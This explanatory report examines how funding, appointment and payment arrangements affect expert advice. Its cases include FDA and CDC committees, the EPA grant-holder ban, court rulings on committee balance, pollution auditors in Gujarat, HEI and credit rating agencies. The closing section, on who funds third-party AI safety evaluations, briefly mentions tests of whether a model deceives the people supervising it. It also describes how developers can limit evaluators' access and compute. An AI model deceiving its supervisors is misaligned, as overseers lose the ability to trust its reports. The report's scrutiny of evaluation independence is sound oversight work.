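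Kyle and Camara used a statistical model to estimate each member's skill and bias separately. They found that members with financial ties tended to be more skilled and more inclined to vote for the drug. Removing the ties in the model only slightly changed the chance that a member would vote yes. An exclusion rule would remove the member as well as the ties, so if the model is right, exclusion gives up skill to correct a small bias. The estimates depend on how well the model distinguishes skill from bias.

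Committee members have expressed a similar worry. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) surveyed 92 members of 11 FDA committees. Many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. They had seen committees at work, but they also belonged to the group that a strict rule would exclude.

The researchers in this debate have funders too. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, part of George Mason University's Law & Economics Center, paid for the 2013 report. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, and the centre's donors include corporations. On the other side, Genevieve Kanter, who published the earlier study of exclusive ties as Pham-Kanter, has received money for research on FDA committees from Arnold Ventures, which campaigns for fuller disclosure. These ties don't show that any result is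 wrong, but they are a reason to check how far each conclusion depends on the researchers' choices. Cooper and Golec's result on voting, for example, changes sign depending on how a conflict is defined.

### Fewer ties on the vaccine committees

Vaccine advice shows how far officials can reduce ties without a complete ban. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) covers 99 voting meetings of the CDC's vaccine committee and 86 of the FDA's from 2000 to 2024. In its data, as noted earlier, the share of CDC committee members declaring conflicts fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. At a meeting with about 14 voting members, that means a fall from about six people to fewer than one.

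Comparing against 2000, the peak year, exaggerates the change somewhat, but the average also fell steeply, from 27.8% in 2000–2007 to 6.2% in 2016–2024. The remaining conflicts were mostly research grants. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members on either committee have reported consulting income, stock or royalties, the ties that pay an adviser personally. The later figures may be too high, because the agencies may have widened their definitions of a conflict.

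The 2007 law can't explain most of the decline in conflicts of interest, because its cap applied to the FDA and the larger fall came at the CDC. On the FDA's vaccine committee, the rate of conflicts started much lower, at 11.1%, and its downward trend was not statistically significant. Kanter and colleagues suggest that greater public scrutiny also contributed.

The CDC was able to staff a vaccine committee almost entirely with people who declared no current tie, but the study doesn't show whether the committee's advice improved. It counted ties and recusals, and didn't measure members' expertise or whether their recommendations were right. The conflict rate would look the same whether officials found equally knowledgeable people without ties or settled for people who knew less.

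The change in advice may also have been smaller than the change in membership, because the CDC already expected members to withdraw from discussions and votes on products for which they had a current conflict. To find out whether the advice improved, researchers could compare old and recent recommendations with what doctors later learned about the vaccines, preferably without knowing which committee had made each recommendation.

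Excluding experts with ties may also be easier for vaccines than for cancer drugs, for which the FDA still regularly grants waivers. How much a committee loses by excluding them depends on how many good candidates remain, which varies between fields.

### Whose money counts?

Whoever decides which ties disqualify an expert can change who gives the advice. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from all of the agency's advisory committees. EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) said that members of three committees had received more than $77 million in such grants over three years while serving. The ban exempted state, tribal and local governments that received grants. It added no restrictions on industry funding, so a scientist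 funded by a chemical company could still serve, subject to the ordinary ethics rules.

A government grant may create a conflict of interest, because these committees check the EPA's science and a scientist who hopes to renew her grant may hesitate to criticise the agency. But a regulated company can lose money if a committee's answer goes against it, while an EPA grant for a different project doesn't depend on the committee's answer. Scientists also propose these projects themselves and compete for the money, with other scientists judging the proposals. The exemption for state officials weakens the EPA's argument further, because if its grants compromise a university scientist, they should also compromise a state official whose department receives them.

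The ban also threatened to remove people who were hard to replace. COGR's *EPA Advisory Boards and Committees* (2017), a letter from higher education associations, warned that it would exclude the country's most proficient experts. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises court briefs arguing that the EPA directs its grants towards new environmental questions, so the scientists who win them become experts in the narrow subjects on which the agency is likely to need advice.

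Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was serving on a panel about airborne particles when the EPA told him in March 2018 to give up either his grant or his seat. He kept the grant, and the EPA ended his service. Judge Denise Cote (2020) described his case in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* and ruled that the ban on grant holders was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it lacked adequate reasons. Under the earlier rules, members with grants had disclosed their finances and withdrawn when a committee discussed their own research. The EPA hadn't explained why this was no longer enough or cited any example of a grant holder giving biased advice.

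Cote cancelled the ban in April 2020. Federal appeals courts in Boston and Washington revived two other challenges that lower courts had dismissed (ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, 2020; Justia, *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, 2020). According to E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*, the Washington court faulted the EPA for ignoring how the ban would affect the agency's legal duties to use science.

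Cote's ruling did not establish that grant holders are unbiased. She ruled on the quality of the EPA's explanation and left open whether the agency could adopt a similar ban with better reasons. Those might have included a comparison of grant holders' advice with other members' advice, as researchers have done at the FDA. The EPA hadn't even worked out what share of its committee members held grants.

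### Hearing an expert without giving her a vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups of scientists to judge whether substances and other exposures cause cancer. The members who make that judgement must be free of conflicts of interest. IARC can still use some of the knowledge this would exclude, because it can bring in an expert with a conflict as an "invited specialist" if the group needs her knowledge. She may join the discussion, but she doesn't draft the sections on cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

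An FDA waiver, by contrast, lets an expert with a conflict vote. The FDA's guest speakers are closer to IARC's arrangement, because they present information to a committee but aren't members of it. The agency can let a guest with a conflict speak without a formal waiver if the guest acknowledges the interest at the meeting. GAO counted 22 guest speakers at the 17 opioid meetings, and 15 of them made statements about their financial interests.

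IARC's rule reduces a specialist's influence but doesn't end it, because someone who knows more than anyone else in the room can still sway the vote. The rule also needs a list of disqualifying ties, so it can go wrong in the same way as the EPA's. However, a mistake in the list does less harm under IARC's rule. If the EPA had treated its grant holders as invited specialists, Adams would have lost his say in the panel's conclusions, but the panel could still have asked him about airborne particles.

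## Does balanced membership cancel out bias?

Instead of excluding interested experts, officials can invite them from opposing sides in the hope that their biases cancel, but averaging their opinions rarely achieves this. If two advisers report the true score plus biases of *b*₁ and *b*₂, their average is wrong by (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2. For example, if an industry consultant scores a product 20 points too high and a campaigner scores it 10 points too low, their average is 5 points too high. The errors cancel only if they are equal and opposite, and officials who don't know the biases can't arrange that. A better argument for balance is that opponents can check each other's claims.

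### Why opposed experts can reveal more

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, analysed a decision maker who takes advice from experts with a stake in the decision. They found that consulting a second expert after the first never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

In an invented example, a product's true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An industry expert knows the score and wants the official to act on a figure 10 points higher, and the official knows this. If the expert named an exact score, the official would subtract 10. Expecting that, the expert would add another 10. The official would expect that too, and would soon be unable to learn anything from exact scores.

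The expert can still credibly reveal whether the score is above or below 30, but nothing more precise. The official then acts on the midpoint of the range she reports, which is 15 or 65. If the true score is exactly 30, the expert wants the official to act on 40, halfway between the two, so she gains nothing by lying. She prefers 15 if the score is lower and 65 if it is higher.

Suppose a campaigner joins who also knows the score but wants the official to act on a figure 10 points below it. The industry expert speaks first and says whether the score is above 20. If it is, the campaigner says whether it is above 80. The official can now distinguish three ranges and acts on 10, 50 or 90. Again, neither expert gains by lying. At a true score of 20, the industry expert wants 30, which is halfway between 10 and 50. At a true score of 80, the campaigner wants 70, which is halfway between 50 and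 90. The official's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 18 points to about 14.

A second industry expert would not have helped. Wherever the official drew the two lines, one of the experts would sometimes gain by claiming that the score was in a higher range than it was, so the official would again learn only whether the score was above or below 30.

Even opposed experts don't reveal everything they know if each speaks only once. Krishna and Morgan found that they can reveal all of it in a longer debate, where an expert can rebut what the other has said.

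These results depend on assumptions that real committees often fail to meet. The official must know which way each expert leans, and by how much. Both experts must also know the facts. Krishna and Morgan (1999) describe them as "perfectly informed" in a working-paper version of *A Model of Expertise*. If only the company has seen the full trial data, a campaigner can't tell whether the company's consultant is exaggerating. The experts can't be too biased either, because Krishna and Morgan found in the same paper that two extremists are of no value. In the example, the three ranges disappear once each expert wants to move the score by 25 points or more.

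The official in the model also listens to both sides and then decides alone, whereas committee members with a stake in the outcome usually vote. Opposing votes can still cancel out. If two members of a committee of twelve always vote yes and two always vote no, a yes needs five of the other eight votes, the same majority as if those eight had met alone. But officials may misjudge which members will oppose each other. For example, the FDA advisers with ties to a sponsor's competitors tended, if anything, to support the sponsor's drug.

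### What US law means by balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee has to perform. Agencies must also guard against inappropriate influence from special interests and from the "appointing authority", the official who chooses the members. Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, applied these requirements to the CDC's vaccine committee in a March 2026 ruling (Murphy, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

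Under federal regulations, agencies should consider which groups the advice could affect and search widely for candidates. A technical committee should include people with qualifications and experience relevant to its task. Until December 2025, agencies also had to write a plan for achieving balance whenever they set up or renewed a committee. These rules don't set the number of seats for each view, and courts accept that an agency can balance a committee in many ways.

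The balance clause covers viewpoints and functions, not income, so members' funder ties don't determine whether a committee satisfies it.

### A climate panel formed in secret

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Their report, published that July, questioned the severity of global warming and departed from the broad scientific consensus. The EPA cited the report 22 times in its proposal to repeal the "endangerment finding", the determination that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare.

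Two campaign organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued, alleging that officials had concealed the group for months and chosen every member for scepticism about climate science (Environmental Defense Fund, 2025). Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the Act applied to the group, but he found no irreparable injury and refused an injunction (Mealey's, *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA*, 2025). On 30 January 2026 he declared that the Energy Department, Wright and the group had violated the Act.

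It is less clear whether the judge ruled on the balance of the Climate Working Group's membership. Environmental Defense Fund had asked him to declare specifically that the membership wasn't fairly balanced. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* summarises the judgment without mentioning such a declaration. It reports that the working group was not exempt from the Act and that the government had remedied the harm to the plaintiffs by disclosing records. Environmental Defense Fund's own announcement, *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), doesn't mention a specific finding on balance either, although the plaintiffs had every reason to publicise one.

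In one of the emails that the government had to release, an Energy Department official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. In another, members learned that the EPA would wait for their work and use it in its rulemaking. The department had therefore chosen both the members and the question with a particular decision in mind. Young nevertheless dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act.

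Wright said he wanted to bring "clarity and balance" to climate science. On this view, a panel of sceptics balances a field in which most experts disagree with them. Krishna and Morgan's model offers some support for hearing dissenters, provided the other side can answer. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal, but they couldn't challenge the report before the EPA relied on it because the department had kept it secret until the EPA released its proposal.

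### Replacing the vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, an article from Children's Health Defense, which has appealed Murphy's ruling. Few members had declared a conflict the year before. Kennedy announced the first replacements two days after the dismissals.

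The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new appointments. On 16 March 2026, Murphy found that the groups would probably succeed in showing that the committee wasn't fairly balanced. The preliminary ruling was meant to apply until the court decides the full case.

Murphy based his decision mainly on expertise. He counted at most six of the 15 members then serving as having meaningful experience in vaccines. Two of those six had joined in late February, after the groups asked for the order, and he assumed without checking that they were qualified. He therefore found that only four of the 13 members he assessed had enough experience. For another six, including a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon, he found no vaccine expertise in the evidence before him. The remaining three had some relevant experience, which he thought fell short of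 expertise. One of them, Retsef Levi, was a professor of operations management whose only two papers on vaccines in the court record dated from 2025.

Murphy reasoned that a lack of expertise can also be a lack of balance, because people outside a field can't represent the range of views within it. The committee's charter also required members to know about vaccines or immunisation, so expertise was part of the "functions to be performed".

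Kennedy's selection process also counted against him. Appointments had usually taken about two years, during which the CDC invited nominations from professional bodies and academic centres, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Murphy calculated that the new process had taken less than four months even on the most generous assumptions. Kennedy had also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that study the evidence and draft recommendations, on the grounds that they represented "special interest groups". In the theory's terms, this removed informed people who could have contested the new members' claims.

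The medical groups also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines and that he had exerted undue influence. Murphy did not decide the claim of undue influence. The members didn't always agree, splitting 8 to 3 over hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

Siri, who opposes the ruling, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety, so adding people who worried about safety moved the committee towards balance. But this argument about viewpoints doesn't answer the ruling, which was about expertise. Kennedy could have appointed critics who had spent their careers studying vaccine safety.

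Siri's other complaint is stronger. Government lawyers filed no detailed evidence of the members' credentials and relied on short summaries from the committee's website. Murphy acknowledged that further evidence might show that the members had more relevant experience. Levi told *The Defender* that he didn't understand how a judge could assess their qualifications himself.

### The remedy and the appeal

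Murphy suspended the 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken. He refused to decide which members should stay, because choosing among the many possible ways to balance the committee was the agency's job. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments.

At the appeal hearing on 6 October 2026, Chief Judge David Barron said that this part of the order didn't explain why suspending the members was legally justified, and that it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address (Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). Malone and Glasspool Malone report in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* that another judge asked whether the paediatricians would still be harmed if the suspended members returned and adopted the recommendation they wanted. The paediatricians' lawyer said yes, because the committee would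 still be unbalanced. Robert Malone is one of the suspended members, so he has a stake in how readers see the hearing. But the judge's question is a good one, because a legal duty of balance governs who sits on the committee, and an unbalanced committee can still give sound advice.

According to Jaxen's newsletter article *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, which criticises the ruling, the appeal was still pending in mid-November. By then the CDC had cancelled three meetings, scheduled the next for February 2027 and asked for new nominations.

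Courts can stop an unbalanced committee but can't easily replace it with a balanced one, and the resulting delay has affected insurance coverage. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but the committee couldn't meet to recommend it. *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, from Money Talks News, explains that most private insurers therefore don't have to cover the vaccine.

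### Interests, viewpoints and expertise

A committee can be balanced in one way and lopsided in another. Consultants to two rival manufacturers would balance each other's commercial interests on a vaccine committee, but both might favour more vaccination. Equal numbers of supporters and critics would balance viewpoints, but they might all lack the expertise to spot a flaw in a clinical trial. A committee made up entirely of vaccine specialists could spot the flaw, but its members might share an assumption that none of them questions.

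A committee that gives half its seats to each side can also mislead, because it will make a question look evenly contested even if nine in ten specialists agree on it. Officials can avoid this by having interested experts from each side present their cases and answer each other, then leaving the vote to members without ties. This arrangement is closer to Krishna and Morgan's model than a committee on which the opponents vote, and it needs only one capable advocate for each side.

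The person who chooses the members and the advocates may be the interested party. A minister who has already announced a policy has a stake in advice that supports it, even if no company has ever paid him, and the members' disclosure forms wouldn't reveal that stake. The Act does list the appointing authority alongside special interests as a possible source of undue influence, but neither 2026 ruling is known to have decided whether an official had exerted it.

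### An untied chair and majority

Medical organisations often use a weaker rule, which allows some members to have ties as long as the chair and most members don't. This keeps more specialists than excluding everyone with ties, and it doesn't require officials to find an opponent for every interest. A chair without ties is useful because the chair can influence who speaks, how long a discussion lasts and how a draft describes disagreement.

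The majority requirement protects against bias less than it seems to. It allows five members with ties on a committee of twelve. If all five vote for a product, they need only two more votes for a majority, so the committee can support the product even if five of the seven members without ties oppose it. Ties usually have a milder effect. In the earlier voting example, two members with exclusive ties changed the result at about one meeting in 25, and five would change it at about one in ten.

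The rule also works only if organisations follow it, and many guideline producers, as described earlier, have broken their own rules. Even if they all complied, an official who wanted a particular answer could still choose a chair and members who had no ties but already agreed with him.

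## What happens when the reviewed party no longer chooses or pays its reviewer?

Rules about members' ties don't determine who picks the reviewers, which can matter more than who pays them. A company that hires an outside reviewer has three powers over her: it pays her, it chose her over other qualified reviewers, and it can drop her if it dislikes what she writes. Disclosure leaves the company with all three, but a funder can keep paying and give up the other two. For example, companies can pay into a common fund that decides which reviewer to send and whether to use her again. Some people have proposed pooled funds or insurance to pay for reviews of AI companies.

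A simple model shows how the powers differ. Suppose that an auditor can either measure a factory's emissions or write down a passing figure without measuring. Inventing the figure saves her the cost of measuring, *c*. It may also please the factory, whose future business is worth *V* to her. Let *d* be how much more likely the factory is to hire her again after a passing figure than after an honest failing one. If someone catches an invented figure with probability *p*, and being caught costs her *F*, then inventing it pays when

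*dV* + *c* > *pF*

The source of her fee doesn't appear in this formula. If somebody other than the factory assigns the auditors, *d* is zero even if the factory's money funds the audit. But an auditor who has no reason to please the factory can still save *c* by staying at home, so someone also has to check her work. The formula leaves out gratitude, which may sway a reviewer who knows whose money she is receiving.

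### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside environmental auditor. Normally, the factory chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a treatment group and left the rest under the usual system.

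In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

In the usual audits, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particles, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, when 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, they missed at least 88% of violations. They systematically reported emissions just below the limit.

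Disclosure could not have corrected these reports, because the regulator already knew that plants hired and paid their auditors. Even if it had assumed that the figures were too low on average and adjusted them all upward, it could not have told from the reports which plants were dirty when clean and dirty plants both reported figures just under the limit.

Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Better auditors can't explain the difference, because the auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them.

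Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The biggest polluters made most of the reductions. Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited* quotes the researchers' explanation that the plants presumably understood the regulator would now receive more reliable reports.

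The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Random assignment, central payment and re-measurement all began together, which in the model's terms reduced *d* to zero and raised *p*. Pay for accuracy began a year later, so a change between the two years is some evidence of its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that other engineers were checking their readings. The treatment removed all three of the plants' powers at once, so it can't show whether the plants could safely have kept paying the auditors.

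The state regulator later adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that plants now have to upload their audit reports to an online system. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, told Quartz that the main lesson was to stop competition among auditors from lowering standards. He thought the advice mattered less in the United States, where automated equipment often measures emissions.

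India's national rules follow the experiment only in part. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they provide for random assignment of auditors. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that they also let regulators hire auditors for inspections and companies hire them to check their own compliance. A company can reasonably choose its own adviser for private advice on its emissions, but if regulators start to rely on audits that companies pay for in place of inspections, the old conflict of interest will return.

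### A research institute with two opposed funders

Interested parties kept paying for the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts. The EPA and the car industry set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. Both have a stake in its findings, because the EPA sets limits on air pollution and manufacturers pay much of the cost of meeting them.

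Funders have a say in who runs the Health Effects Institute (HEI). According to its slides, the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of directors, which then appoints the scientific committees without the sponsors' approval. A research committee chooses studies by open competition, and a separate review committee examines the results and publishes a commentary with each study. According to HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), nobody affiliated with a sponsor can sit on the board or the committees, and HEI takes no positions on policy.

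The sponsors therefore can't drop a reviewer whose findings they dislike, but they suggest research topics and decide every five years whether to keep funding the institute. In the year to June 2025, EPA money made up about 56% of HEI's income of $13.3 million, and industry money about 40%, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025*. Within that total, EPA grants for HEI's original programme on air pollution fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry's contributions to HEI as a whole stayed at about $5.3 million.

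The drop may partly reflect the timing of payments. HigherGov, which republishes federal award records, lists a new EPA grant to that programme of $15 million over five years, starting in September 2025. But the grant averages $3 million a year, well below the 2024 figure. A design that relies on two funders to balance each other is weaker if one of them can cut its share.

HEI's best-known test began in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles. The agency relied partly on two studies that linked these particles to earlier death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society's study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a difference of 17%. Industry and members of Congress questioned the methods, and some demanded that the data be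 made public. Others replied that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise a reanalysis, so they chose the institution that would review them but not the reviewers. An expert panel appointed by HEI's board selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. A different panel reviewed the team's work.

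In the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found an increase of 28% for the Six Cities Study, compared with the original 26%, and 18% for the larger study, compared with 17%. It couldn't audit the air measurements behind the larger study, so it built a new set from historical data and found essentially the same results.

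The team then changed the assumptions. Adding factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, made no material difference. But the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and for the tendency of neighbouring cities to resemble each other. In the Six Cities Study, the link weakened substantially when the team accounted for the decline in particle levels over time, though it remained statistically significant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. HEI's review panel agreed, and warned that no single study of this kind can establish cause and effect.

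The reanalysis largely supported the EPA, although vehicle makers were paying about half of HEI's usual budget. It also gave critics of the EPA a reason to look more closely at sulphur dioxide. This is encouraging, but one result can't prove that HEI is immune to its funders' influence. The EPA and the vehicle makers wanted different answers, so almost any finding would have disappointed one of them. A better test would be a question on which both want the same answer, such as whether a fuel additive is harmful when the EPA has required it and the companies have adopted it.

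HEI's energy programme also takes money from the companies whose activities it studies, including ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and ExxonMobil. One of its studies found that oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around the sites it examined in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure. HEI published both findings, though its sponsors would probably welcome the second more than the first.

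Doubts about the model began soon after HEI was founded. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) responded to a request from Congress to examine whether HEI's structure was adequate, whether its research was credible and whether it had reduced disputes. The reanalysis didn't end the dispute over the two studies. In 2013 the science committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the studies' data, because its chairman wanted outsiders to be able to check the results. Critics who share this view think a trusted intermediary can't replace public data, however carefully it chooses its reviewers.

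The funders' remaining powers could still influence the board in ways that a published study would not show. A sponsor that must approve the board's members can block a candidate it considers hostile, and a board that needs its funding renewed may avoid topics that would upset both sponsors.

### Credit ratings, where the issuer still chooses

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies that sell bonds, called *issuers*, are to repay. Issuers usually hire and fire the agencies, so they hold all three powers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave many mortgage-backed securities ratings that proved far too high.

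Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence of *rating shopping*, in which issuers look for the agency that will give the highest rating and agencies inflate their ratings to win the business. Shopping can bias ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose that three agencies make independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale. If the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest, the published rating will be about 0.85 of a step too high on average. Investors could subtract that amount only if they knew how many agencies the issuer had consulted.

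After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed credit rating agencies to heavier penalties for inaccurate ratings and made them disclose more about their performance. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, so issuers continued to choose and pay the agencies that rated their securities.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no evidence that the law made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers think the agencies were protecting their reputations. An agency that fears punishment for an overoptimistic rating can reduce that risk by rating everything lower, but this doesn't help investors tell good bonds from bad ones. The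 study covers only corporate bonds, so it doesn't show how the law affected ratings of mortgage securities, which had been the most inflated.

Some economists and think tanks defend the issuer-pays system. The Progressive Policy Institute argues that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that even in the mortgage markets, higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years. But an agency can rank securities in the right order and still rate all of them too high. An investor who takes a top rating to mean "almost certain to repay" can then lose money, even if lower-rated securities do worse.

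Lucas argues that ending issuer payment wouldn't be enough to make ratings more accurate. The auditor model gives this view some support, because removing the incentive to please the issuer gives a rating agency no reason to work harder. In Gujarat, the researchers also checked the auditors' work and eventually paid them for accuracy.

### When nobody can repeat the measurement

The Gujarat researchers could check an auditor's work by sending another engineer to the same chimney. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single repeat reading might mislead them, but a consistent gap across many readings would expose an auditor who invented figures. A credit rating is harder to check. Investors may wait years to learn whether a bond defaults, and one default doesn't prove that the agency underestimated the risk, so they can judge an agency only by its record across many bonds.

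Much expert advice is even harder to check. If a committee recommends a limit on a chemical and the government adopts it, nobody will observe what would have happened under a different limit. HEI's reanalysis confirmed the original calculations almost exactly, but deciding whether particles caused the deaths still depended partly on judgement.

An agency could ask a second committee the same question without showing it the first committee's answer. If the two disagreed, officials would know that the advice depended on who gave it. Agreement would be less informative, because both committees might have read the same biased trials. Paying members for agreeing with the other committee could make the advice worse, because a member who noticed a flaw in the evidence would earn more by keeping quiet.

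Random assignment also requires a pool of people who can do the same job. One qualified engineer can replace another in inspecting a chimney, but a narrow scientific field may have only a few leading specialists, and they may all hope to work for the same companies. Taking the choice away from the company under review would stop it from hiring only sympathetic reviewers, but the specialists could still hope to work for it. Unless reviewers were drawn at random, as in Gujarat, an official would choose them, and that official may also have a stake in the answer.

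## Who pays for AI safety evaluations?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as *frontier developers*, have much the same power over their outside reviewers as factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. They choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), and most evaluations happen only if the company agrees. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a developer's AI models or safety practices. Some evaluators refuse developers' money, but even they need a developer's permission to test a model before its release.

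### From a test to a system card

The developer gives the evaluator access to a model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The evaluator sets tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and counts how often the model succeeds. Some tests also examine how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such assessments can confirm developers' claims about their models' critical capabilities and safeguards.

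The developer then usually publishes the results in a *system card*, a report released with the model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The evaluator may also publish its own report, but few officials are likely to study it closely. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation, some of whom said that policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to read such reports in detail.

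A developer can influence the result without anyone falsifying it, because the developer often controls how much testing the evaluator can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. An evaluator who makes 10 attempts will see no successes about 60% of the time, while one who makes 100 attempts will see none less than 1% of the time. Each attempt uses computing time, which the developer may supply. An evaluator who is short of computing credits, time or determination is therefore more likely to report that the model can't do the task, which is usually the result the developer wants.

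The developer also decides what the evaluator can see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations so far haven't included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether their internal safeguards are good enough.

### The funders behind the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

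Much of the funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than if it had been allocated by chance. Some concentration beyond chance is expected, because a foundation that specialises in AI risk will naturally support several evaluators in a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a few specialised private organisations and a few government agencies. Still, if two evaluators depend on the same donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

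The study could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably understates how many evaluators take developers' money. It also covers only evaluations that developers cited. If a developer omitted an unfavourable outside test from its system card, the study would miss both the test and its funder.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tests AI models and studies trends in the industry, depends heavily on one donor. Its *Funders* shows that it received about $47.8 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) between June 2022 and October 2026, about 96% of the donations for which it lists an amount. Counting smaller gifts and income from paid work would lower that share somewhat.

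### Ties other than fees

Free access to a developer's models can matter as much as a fee, because an evaluator that loses it can no longer do its main job, whoever pays its staff. An evaluator's employees may also hope to work for a developer they are testing, since developers can usually pay much more than a non-profit can. People who have moved from a developer to an evaluator may still own shares in the developer, or have friendships or grievances there.

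An evaluator can also own shares in the industry it evaluates. Epoch AI, for example, invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, so it would gain if the industry did well. But these investments are part of a diversified portfolio, so a single evaluation is unlikely to change the portfolio's value by much.

Donors can also have a stake in a developer. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led the first large investment round in the AI developer Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, invested in the same round. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also recommended a grant of about $2.2 million to the evaluator Apollo Research, according to its *Apollo Research General Support*. Someone who still owns shares in Anthropic would benefit from a favorable evaluation of its models or an unfavorable one of a competitor's.

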